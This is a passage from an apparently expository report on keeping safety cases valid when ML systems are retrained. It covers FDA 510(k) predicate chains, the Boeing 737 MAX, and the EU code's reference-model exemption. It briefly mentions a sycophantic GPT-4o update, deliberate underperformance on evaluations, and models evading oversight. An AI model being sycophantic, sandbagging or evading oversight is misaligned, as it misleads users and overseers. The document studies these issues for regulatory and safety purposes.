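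When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to change the model, engineers assess which parts of the safety case are affected. Picardi and colleagues expect people to make this assessment, because it requires understanding why each monitor exists. Sometimes the engineers restrict where the system operates instead of changing the model. If the model needs retraining, the engineers choose a method that disturbs as little of the safety case as possible, repeat the affected AMLAS activities and update the monitors.

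This works well for evidence about data. If nobody has altered the old images, their labels don't need rechecking. It works much less well for evidence about behaviour, because a network's behaviour can change even when most of its parameters are frozen. Many of the emergent misalignment experiments left every original parameter untouched and trained only a small add-on, and the models' behaviour still changed on unrelated subjects. The hardest part of the problem is partly assuring a model that has learned in increments, and Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy for this yet.

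### Tagging evidence with its conditions

Change-impact analysis looks for the claims and evidence that a change could invalidate. The York method that Fenelon and colleagues tried at Dungeness B required engineers to trace the effects of a change through the safety case by hand. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) automated part of this work for a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. One possible change is moving the vehicle to a factory with narrower corridors or different speeds.

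They tag each piece of evidence with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive", and write its conditions as a formula or a measurable quantity where they can. One claim in their example is that braking for an obstacle that isn't there is harmless, which holds only if any vehicle behind stays at least its own maximum braking distance away. If a new factory uses heavier vehicles that need longer to stop, a search for "braking distance" finds the claim, and the software can check whether the required gap is still maintained. A diagram of the safety case then shows any invalid evidence in red.

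If all the evidence remains valid, engineers only update the recorded values. If some is no longer valid, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the change undermines the structure of the argument, people have to rewrite the argument. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar semi-automated method to a pedestrian detector. The method traces a change in the expected inputs through to the data sets and performance requirements that depend on them.

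The software can find only conditions that someone has recorded, so it would probably have missed the assumption behind the Ariane 5 failure. Cheng and colleagues accept that a safety case may have such gaps and suggest repeating some of the original tests even when all the evidence appears valid.

### Working through one retraining

Suppose the detector in the manufacturer's cars tends to miss people in wheelchairs. The developers collect 5,000 images of wheelchair users, freeze the early layers of the network and retrain the later ones. The camera, computer, brakes and roads stay the same.

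| Evidence in the old safety case | What it depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list and tolerable miss rate | Task, roads and speeds | Valid |
| Braking distances | Brakes and vehicle weight | Valid |
| Processing time per image | Network size and computer | Valid |
| Label checks on the old images | Old images and labels | Valid, but the new images need checking |
| Balance of the training data | Whole set of training images | Needs checking again |
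| Rates of missed and false detections | All trained parameters | Invalid |
| Filter that rejects unfamiliar images | Training images | Needs updating |
| 30,000 encounters without a recorded miss | All trained parameters | Invalid as a result, but the recordings are reusable |

The filter is easy to overlook because the developers haven't changed it. It rejects images unlike the original training data, which included few wheelchairs. If left unchanged, it may discard the wheelchair images that the detector has just learned to recognise. A search for everything tagged "training images" would find the filter.

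The service record loses most of its value as a test result, but if the manufacturer kept the sensor recordings, it can run all 30,000 encounters through the new detector in a few days. Suppose the new detector misses two pedestrians that the old one detected. With two failures, the 95% limit is about 6.3/n, compared with 3/n for no failures, so the replay supports a pfd below 2.1 in 10,000. If the safety case requires one in 10,000, this evidence does not yet justify deploying the new detector, even if it is much better at recognising wheelchairs.

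The developers might add those two encounters to the training data and retrain the detector until it makes no errors in the replay. They would then need fresh recordings to test it, because passing a test that the detector was adjusted to pass is little evidence of how it performs otherwise. A replay also cannot show how a pedestrian or another driver would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

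The improvement that the retraining was meant to make needs its own test. If the new detector recognises all of 300 wheelchair users it has not seen before, it probably misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, a 1% miss rate for them would add only 0.00002 to the overall probability of failure on demand (pfd). But that miss rate would be a hundred times the rate allowed for pedestrians in general, so the safety case should state a separate requirement for wheelchair users.

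### Reusing formal proofs

For some small networks, engineers can prove that the output stays within safe bounds for every input in a given range. Retraining changes the network's weights, so the original proof does not cover the retrained network, but parts of it may be reusable.

Consider an invented network that turns one reading, x, between 0 and 1, into a brake command that must stay below 1. Its first layer calculates

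a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − x),

and its second layer outputs 0.5a + 0.3b. Both a and b always lie between 0 and 1. The engineers record a slightly wider envelope, from 0 to 1.2, and prove that any a and b within it give an output of at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.96. This second step doesn't mention how the first layer calculates a and b.

Suppose retraining changes the first layer to a = max(0, 2.1x − 0.95) and b = max(0, 1.05 − x). The largest values are 1.15 and 1.05. Both are inside the envelope, so the output is still safe and the second layer needs no new analysis. In a network with many layers, this can avoid most of the repeat analysis.

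If retraining had instead produced a = max(0, 2.3x − 1), a could reach 1.3 and the old proof would no longer apply. The network would still be safe because a is large only when b is small, so the output would never exceed 0.665. Engineers therefore need a new proof when a retrained network leaves the envelope, but the network may still be safe. A wider envelope would cover more retrained networks, but it is harder to prove safe. Here, an envelope reaching 1.25 would already allow an output of 1.

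Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan developed conditions of this kind in 2021 and tried them on a one-tenth-scale model vehicle. Shubham Ugare and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea, called proof transfer, to networks compressed by rounding or deleting parameters. They recorded shapes at intermediate layers, each sufficient to prove the property, and checked whether the compressed networks stayed within them. This made verification up to 4.1 times faster.

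Another method reuses the way a proof was divided into cases instead of its bounds. A verifier often can't prove a property for all inputs at once, so it splits the problem into cases, and splits those again until it can settle each one. Finding good splits takes much of the time. In 2023, Ugare and colleagues saved the splits from the old network and started from them when checking the new one. Verification was 2.4 times faster on average for classifiers of small images, and 3.8 times faster for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The verifier still checks every case on the new network, so poor splits can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

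Guanqin Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used the old proof to predict which cases were most likely to contain a violation, and checked those first. On 1,445 problems from 15 image classifiers, their method found violations faster than the 2023 method and was about as fast when the property held. Finding violations quickly is useful during development, when many retrained candidates will fail.

These speed-ups are modest compared with the difficulty of the original proofs. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 artificial neurons each, and the image classifiers handle handwritten digits or photographs 32 pixels wide. The properties are also narrow, typically that a classifier's answer for a particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

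Statistical guarantees extend to larger networks. One method adds random noise to an image many times, takes the network's most common answer, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the image could change without altering that answer. When developers compress the network, Ugare and colleagues (2024) estimate how often the old and new versions disagree on noisy images and subtract this from the old majority. The estimate needs only a fairly small sample if the versions seldom disagree. Reusing the old result in this way was up to about three times faster than starting again, and it worked on an ImageNet network with about 25 million parameters. Each guarantee covers a single image and holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

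Most of these experiments changed networks by rounding or deleting parameters rather than training them to do something new. Proof reuse is therefore better suited to the last stage of AMLAS, when engineers fit a finished model onto a vehicle's computer, than to the wheelchair retraining. It could also help with a small network that converts detections into brake commands. Engineers have no formal definition of the property they would need to prove for the detector itself or for behaviour such as sycophancy, so they have to test the new version.

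## Approval by comparison with an earlier approved product

Testing every new version from scratch is expensive, so regulators in several industries let a manufacturer do less testing if they have already approved a similar product. The manufacturer must then show that the new product is equivalent to the old one, or at least no worse. This is a comparative standard, unlike an absolute standard, which requires the product to be safe enough regardless of what came before it.

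French railway law requires anyone who changes a railway system to keep its overall safety "globally at least equivalent" to that of the existing system or of comparable ones. The word "globally" permits trade-offs. New signalling that would prevent three deaths a decade in collisions but cause one more at level crossings could pass, although the people at the crossings would be worse off. The second premise would require separate arguments for collisions and for crossings.

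The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a more detailed comparative standard to medical devices. The riskiest devices, such as implanted pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate device. In 2013, the FDA granted 2,895 clearances through this process and only 44 premarket approvals (Shapiro, 2014, *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*).

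### The 510(k) test

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the test as a series of decisions. Reviewers first check that the predicate is legally on the market. A device can't serve as a predicate if FDA has removed it from sale or a court has found it mislabelled or adulterated.

Reviewers then ask whether the two devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. The diseases and patients may differ, within limits. One manufacturer had clearance for a surgical tool that destroys heart tissue and wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment requires a maze-like pattern of cuts, which might not work and might damage the surrounding tissue. FDA decided this was a new intended use because the earlier review had not considered either possibility. In such cases, according to the guidance, the predicate is "not an adequate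 'proxy'" for an independent assessment.

If a new device has the same intended use as its predicate, reviewers compare the two devices' materials, design, energy source and other features. If the technology is the same, the new device is substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, reviewers ask whether the differences raise new kinds of safety questions. A laser for dissecting embryos fails this test if its predicate is a mechanical cutter, because reviewers must ask whether the laser could overheat the embryo, a question that did not arise for the cutter.

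Finally, reviewers decide whether the manufacturer's test methods are acceptable and whether the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. FDA asks for laboratory tests before animal studies, and for animal studies before trials on patients. In 2014 its main device office requested clinical data for fewer than 10% of submissions.

A manufacturer may not show equivalence by matching its device's intended use to one predicate and its technology to another. This rule is sensible because two partial matches don't provide a single earlier device whose record applies to the new one. The manufacturer may still borrow a test method from a third device. For example, the maker of a knee implant with a new coating can test it with the methods another company used for the same coating on a hip implant.

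| Premise | What the 510(k) test checks |
|---|---|
| Sound evidence about the old system | That the predicate is legally on the market |
| Same hazard and claim | Intended use |
| Shared causes of behaviour | Materials, design, energy source and other features |
| No harsher setting | Patients and place of use, as part of intended use |
| Harmless known differences | Whether they raise new questions, and test results |
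| Enough direct evidence | Whatever performance tests FDA requests |

The check on the first premise is the weakest, because a device can be on the market without having a good record. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves, and a device under such a recall can still be a predicate. The predicate's own clearance may also have relied on comparison with an earlier device. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that 137 of the 141 predicates cited by new machine-learning devices in 2024 had themselves come through the 510(k) process.

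The check on shared causes suits a catheter better than a trained model, because the model's behaviour depends on its training images as well as its design. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public summaries of 98 cleared programs that help doctors interpret medical images. None explained how people had labelled the training images, and 56 did not describe how the developers had established the correct answers. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more, but a manufacturer that wants to cite one of these programs as a predicate has little public information to compare its own product against.

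Under its guidance, FDA may require tests on actual patients if a manufacturer changes how software analyses a patient's anatomy or physiology. How well the 510(k) process works for learned components therefore depends mostly on the performance data and only slightly on comparing the product's features with those of the earlier one.

### Drift along a chain of predicates

A newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. Suppose a device has ten important features and each generation changes one of them. Every device then shares nine features with its predicate, but the tenth descendant may share none with the original.

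Performance can drift too. Imagine a program for reading mammograms that misses 5% of cancers. A successor that misses a tenth more, or 5.5%, would probably look equivalent even in a test on 1,000 cancers. If ten generations in a row each get worse by a tenth, the last one misses

5% × 1.1^10 = 13%

of cancers, although every comparison along the way seemed satisfactory. In 2024 the typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, so ten generations would take about 22 years.

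Ten losses in a row are unlikely unless something such as pressure to cut costs pushes manufacturers in that direction. If each generation is equally likely to improve or worsen by the same factor of 1.1, there is about a 90% chance that the tenth descendant will miss between 3.4% and 7.3% of cancers. A regulator can prevent the drift by requiring each new device to match the original as well as its immediate predecessor, but the 510(k) process doesn't require this. Until 1990 manufacturers had to trace their predicates back to a device sold before May 1976, but only to show that the chain existed.

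Real chains have changed purpose as well as design. Youssef and colleagues traced one that began in 2018 with OsteoDetect, a program for detecting bone fractures. OsteoDetect was a predicate for a program that finds breast lesions on mammograms, and that program became the most common predicate for later breast software. One of its descendants detects prostate cancer. In another chain, a program that detects breast lesions on ultrasound was a predicate for one that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound. The 73 programs that only detect abnormalities or sort urgent cases showed no such mismatches with their ancestors.

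One program's skill at finding fractures is almost no evidence that another program is good at finding breast cancer. The chain makes more sense if the predicate mainly determines which tests the new program must pass, since both programs mark suspicious areas on an image for a doctor to check. The new program's own results then have to supply nearly all the evidence, but those results are often hard for outsiders to find. Youssef and colleagues found published studies for only 13 of the 98 programs.

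Many AI devices also trace back to predicates without AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2023) examined devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and traced more than a third of them to a first-generation predicate that did not use machine learning. The AI's tasks also changed frequently along the chains of predicates, especially in radiology. The share without machine learning had hardly changed by 2024, when 50 of the 141 predicates had none. Such a predicate may have a long and excellent record, but that record includes none of the failures peculiar to trained models, such as errors on patients unlike those in the training data.

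### What recalls can show

Of the 168 machine-learning devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 159 (94.6%) came through the 510(k) process. The median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo, the process for new kinds of device with no suitable predicate. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to look for a predicate.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among 950 AI devices. According to the American Hospital Association's summary, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. The US health department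 told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

These results do not prove that the 510(k) process causes harm. When about 95% of devices come through one process, about 95% of recalls will involve those devices even if the process has no effect on recalls. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found a similar pattern among 903 AI devices. The 43 that had been recalled closely resembled the whole group in medical specialty and type of review.

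Comparing 510(k) devices with one another avoids this problem. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices of all kinds cleared from 2003 to 2018. Manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Devices that cited more predicates also had a slightly higher risk.

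The link with recalled predicates is a useful warning whether or not it is causal, since a device that copies a faulty design may well copy the fault. But banning such predicates would prevent few recalls. Only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused the whole increase in risk, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. The link with the number of predicates is harder to interpret. A complicated device combines features from several older ones and has more parts that can fail, so it would probably be recalled more often under any approval system.

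Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices and found more recalls among those with no information about supporting clinical studies. This fits the idea that more clinical testing would catch faults earlier, but manufacturers who publish their studies may also be more careful in other ways. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high, but the plausible range ran from just under 1 to nearly 11, so the true effect could be very large or absent.

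Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A manufacturer that looks hard for faults may recall more devices than a careless one, and a program that misses cancers may never be recalled, because nobody learns that the cancers were visible. Measuring whether devices improve patients' health would be better, but few manufacturers do it. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers led by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested this way. The recall rate, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence about whether the process is safe.

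### The case for comparison

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, reviewed the 510(k) process at the FDA's request. It concluded that the process could not ensure that devices were safe and effective and that the government should scrap it. Shapiro, a lawyer in private practice, rejects this conclusion.

Shapiro argues that testing should concentrate on what has changed. If a manufacturer adds one feature to a familiar device, repeating every test on the unchanged parts takes time and money away from testing the new feature. Earlier clearances work like precedents in common law, so manufacturers can predict which evidence FDA will want. When a type of device causes injuries, reviewers ask later applicants for data on that problem, and FDA can move that type into the highest risk class, as it proposed in 2014 for a surgical mesh used in pelvic repairs.

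He adds that an absolute standard is less clear than it sounds. Without an earlier device to compare with, the applicant and the reviewers first have to agree on how safe the device must be, which can take up much of the review. Applicants for premarket approval also have to build the evidence for their devices from scratch, because FDA can't use an earlier applicant's data without permission.

These are good arguments for a knee implant. Shapiro defends testing only the difference mainly because the elements of safety can usually be separated, so an engineer can examine a coating's strength without repeating the electrical tests. A retrained network doesn't allow this separation, because retraining can change its behaviour on unrelated cases. Relying on precedents also has the drawback that a mistaken clearance usually remains available to later applicants, since, Shapiro writes, the law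 doesn't allow FDA to disregard it. FDA has rescinded only about 100 clearances in the history of the process.

Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, considers the 510(k) standard of substantial equivalence fundamentally incompatible with machine learning and suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or setting up a new centre to review it. Kim goes too far in describing the 510(k) process as designed to eliminate safety testing, since FDA normally requires performance data. But if none of the earlier devices in an AI device's chain of predicates used AI, the comparison provides little support, and the device's performance data should be nearly as strong as if it had no predicate.

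### Planning changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a cleared model may have to submit it to FDA again. To avoid this, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each change the manufacturer intends to make;
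- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version passes.

A webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), describes an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to work faster. The plan allows this only if the share of cancers the model finds and the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked both stay above set levels. The retrained model is 20% faster and just as accurate, so the manufacturer may release it. Later the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention this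 change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

Under such a plan, the retrained model has to pass tests that the manufacturer and FDA agreed on before either had seen the results, so nobody has to judge whether it is similar enough to the old one. Agreeing in advance makes it harder to choose favourable tests afterwards. The plan also limits drift, because the manufacturer has to compare each modified version with the unmodified version, and a competitor who cites the device as a predicate must use the version from before the planned changes. In the mammogram example, if the tenth version's miss rate could exceed the original's by at most a tenth, it would miss at most 5.5% of cancers, compared with up to 13% if each version were compared only with the one before it.

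The tests still have to be large enough that a model below the required standard is unlikely to pass by chance. Suppose a plan requires a model to find at least 180 of 200 cancers, or 90%. A model with a true detection rate of 88% would pass about 23% of the time. If the manufacturer trains five such models and tests each on a fresh set of 200 cancers, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after each failure.

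Fixed tests also cover only the failures someone has thought of. None of OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update measured sycophancy, so they would have missed the model's sycophancy even if OpenAI had set the pass marks a year earlier. FDA reduces this risk by recommending that plans contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and that keep the device within its intended use. Those limits are much easier to meet for a program that marks cancers than for one that writes free text. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for advice on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI.

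So far, most manufacturers haven't used the plans. Of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one. FDA issued its first final guidance only in December of that year, so later figures may be higher. The plans are also optional, and a manufacturer that doesn't yet know how it will want to change its model has little to put in one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a similar arrangement for new versions of approved aircraft. A manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. The parts it changes must generally meet current rules, but unaffected parts can often stay under older ones. Boeing's 737 first received a certificate in 1967, and the 737 MAX was added to the same certificate in 2017. The previous generation had a very good safety record, and its pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without training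 in a simulator.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so the aircraft would have handled differently from earlier models. To keep the handling similar, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. MCAS introduced a new hazard because it could also push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

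MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This sensor gave false readings on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both times, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem.

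The earlier 737s' record was sound and most of the aircraft was similar, but the argument failed at the third and fifth premises. On the previous generation, a pilot who pulled back on the control column automatically stopped the tail from pushing the nose further down. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling back. Like the interlocks that AECL left out of the Therac-25, the safeguard had helped produce the good record people were relying on. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a false MCAS command within seconds and deal with it as they would a runaway tail motor on an older 737, but the evidence for this came from a situation with different warning signs.

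The changes also looked safer individually than in combination. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019 and criticised assessing changes separately. It recommended that regulators evaluate the combined effect of changes on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

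Earlier generations of the 737 also received amended certificates and flew well for decades, so the crashes do not show that such certificates are unsafe in general. Requiring a new certificate might not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS was a changed part and therefore already open to review under current rules, and the reviewers could have accepted the same assumption about pilots. A more realistic test would have challenged that assumption. Boeing had used a simulator to see how pilots coped when the tail moved as it would under a false MCAS command, but it did not simulate the sensor failure behind such a command. On both flights, that failure also set off several other alarms, and the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

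## General-purpose AI models compared with a safe reference model

The European Union lets developers use a comparison of this kind for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code written by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code was published on 10 July 2025. Its 21 full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

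Appendix 2 of that chapter excuses a provider from some of the work on a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. Every provider must assess at least four risks: loss of human control over the model, harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on cyberattacks but not on manipulation.

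### The conditions

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its provider has completed the full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.
- The provider making the comparison knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. A provider's own models meet this condition automatically. Another company's model does so if the provider has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including its parameters.
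- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
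- No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are things it can do, from its propensities, which are things it is likely to do in certain situations. For example, a model may be able to lie convincingly but rarely do so.

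The provider must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. Measurement errors can be large. Suppose the reference model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question and the new model can answer 63%. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the new model will score no higher than the reference on a 500-question test about one time in six. A provider who treats any lead of up to two points as negligible will miss the difference more than a third of the time.

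### What a qualifying model is excused from

The main exemption is that the provider doesn't need independent outside experts to evaluate the model before release. The provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the updates that companies otherwise send the AI Office every six months on their most capable models.

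The provider must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. The exemption is therefore narrower than a 510(k) clearance. But the FDA decides whether a device is equivalent before it goes on sale, while the code leaves that decision to the provider. The AI Office may not see the provider's reasoning until the model reaches the market.

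### Working through one model

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and reported on it to the AI Office. The company then trains a smaller, cheaper model, partly on the large model's answers, and wants to use the large model as the safe reference model. The figures in this example are invented.

| Test | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 78% | 70% |
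| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 52% | 38% |
| Laboratory biology (400 questions) | 54% | 55% |
| Gives in to attempts to extract harmful answers | 2% | 6% |

The company has to be confident that the assessment of the large model was sound. If the evaluators used poor prompts and underestimated the model's skill at cyberattacks, they may have judged its risk acceptable when it was not. A small model with the same risk would then pass the comparison.

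**The same hazard and claim.** The small model costs a tenth as much to run, so a propagandist could hold ten times as many persuasive conversations for the same money. The company decides that this is a materially different manipulation scenario, so it gives up the exemption for that risk.

**Shared causes of behaviour.** The small model learned from the large one's answers, so the company has reason to expect similar knowledge. It has less reason to expect similar refusals, and the last row shows that the small model refuses less reliably. Its lower ability does not necessarily make up for this. If the risk of cyberattacks were proportional to both ability and the figure in the last row, the small model's risk would be more than twice the large one's (0.06 × 0.38 compared with 0.02 × 0.52). The company therefore adds the filter that already checks the large model's output, which lowers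 the small model's figure in the last row from 6% to 2%.

The company had planned to let customers download the small model, whereas the large one runs only on the company's servers. Customers could then have removed the filter and retrained the small model not to refuse, which would be a **harsher setting** than the large model's. The company instead keeps the small model on its own servers.

**Harmless known differences.** The small model scored one point higher in biology. With 400 questions, the uncertainty is about seven points either way, so its true lead could be as large as eight points. The company can run a larger test or accept an outside evaluation of biological risk. With 5,000 questions, the uncertainty would fall to about two points, but the company would still have to explain why a possible three-point lead does not matter.

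**Enough direct evidence.** The company runs its own evaluations, including the open-ended testing the code requires, and finds no new ability to carry out cyberattacks. The small model qualifies for that risk. For loss of control, the company has no benchmark that shows how the model would behave given a chance to evade oversight, so it brings in outside evaluators.

A year later, researchers discover that the large model can carry out serious cyberattacks when it has better tools, so it loses its status as a safe reference model. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. That deadline applies only to the exemptions. If the small model's own risk has become unacceptable, a separate rule requires the company to restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards.

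### Where the rule works and where it doesn't

The rule works best for a model that is clearly weaker than one its provider has already assessed. It will rarely apply to a more capable successor, because the successor's higher benchmark scores disqualify it. This limit is sensible because an assessment that found one level of capability acceptable is little evidence about a higher level.

The rule is much less reliable for propensities, because the benchmarks only have to measure capabilities. A change in what the model tends to do therefore disqualifies it only if the provider knows about the change. OpenAI missed such a change in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more sycophantic. Steel's objection also applies to the condition about known differences, since providers that look least hard for differences can meet it most easily.

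Unlike makers of medical devices, who want their devices to do well in tests, AI providers also have an incentive for a new model to do badly, because they then gain an exemption. The chapter partly deals with this by holding the benchmarks to its general standards for model evaluations, which require serious efforts to bring out everything a model can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, where they proposed a benchmark threshold, based on a reference model, for deciding which models are advanced enough to regulate. They recommended measures to stop companies from underperforming on purpose.

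The condition for older models has a different weakness. It accepts a model's presence on the market in place of evidence of safety, as happens with medical predicates. The chapter names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. All three were on the market before the chapter appeared, so each can be a reference model without a full assessment under the code. Their developers had tested them, but against the companies' own criteria. The provider must still have no reason to think the risks unacceptable. More than a year of use might have revealed such a reason, but a rare catastrophic risk could easily remain hidden for much longer.

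The chapter doesn't specify whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. It arguably can't, because its provider has skipped parts of the full assessment. If the AI Office allowed this, capabilities could drift upwards in negligible steps, much as performance can drift along a chain of predicate medical devices.

### The case for proportionality

The best defence of the rule is that fully assessing every model would waste scarce expertise. The chapter assumes that the rules for systemic risk would apply to between 5 and 15 providers, but it warns that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. It treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If outside experts spent that long on each of four risks for 200 models, the work would occupy about 70 teams for a year. Many of those models would be weaker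 than ones that experts had already examined.

EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), written partly by AI Office staff in a personal capacity, explains what this means for AI evaluations. An evaluation must provide useful information about the risk, no equally effective evaluation may be less burdensome, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. The paper suggests starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more resource-intensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) similarly recommend resource-intensive safety evaluations only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

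Mougan and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity. The HonestCyberEval test shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, which makes the task much easier than a real attack. If the model fails even then, it is unlikely to succeed in practice, so the evaluator can stop testing. If it passes, it may still be harmless, so the evaluator moves on to more realistic and expensive tests such as BountyBench and CyberGym.

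This reasoning supports only part of Appendix 2. Failing an easy test shows that a model lacks an ability, but matching the reference model's score may only mean that both models passed. If both score 98%, the benchmark is too easy to show which is more capable. Mougan and colleagues themselves list sensitivity to meaningful changes in performance among the requirements for a useful evaluation. A provider should therefore choose benchmarks on which the reference model still fails fairly often.

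### Enforcement and guidance

The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers still partly decide what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. Under Appendix 2, they also decide which increases are "minor" and which differences are "material". Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

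Interpretive work in 2026 has addressed other parts of the chapter. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains who inside a company should be responsible for risk. The signatories also meet the AI Office in a taskforce. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce's third meeting covered those two topics. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the taskforce discussed how evidence from real-world use could complement tests before release.

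Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies use Appendix 2, because providers explain the comparison in their reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. Even with more disclosure, comparing models from different companies would be difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' biological evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Most reference models will therefore probably be the provider's own.

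### Safety cases for frontier models

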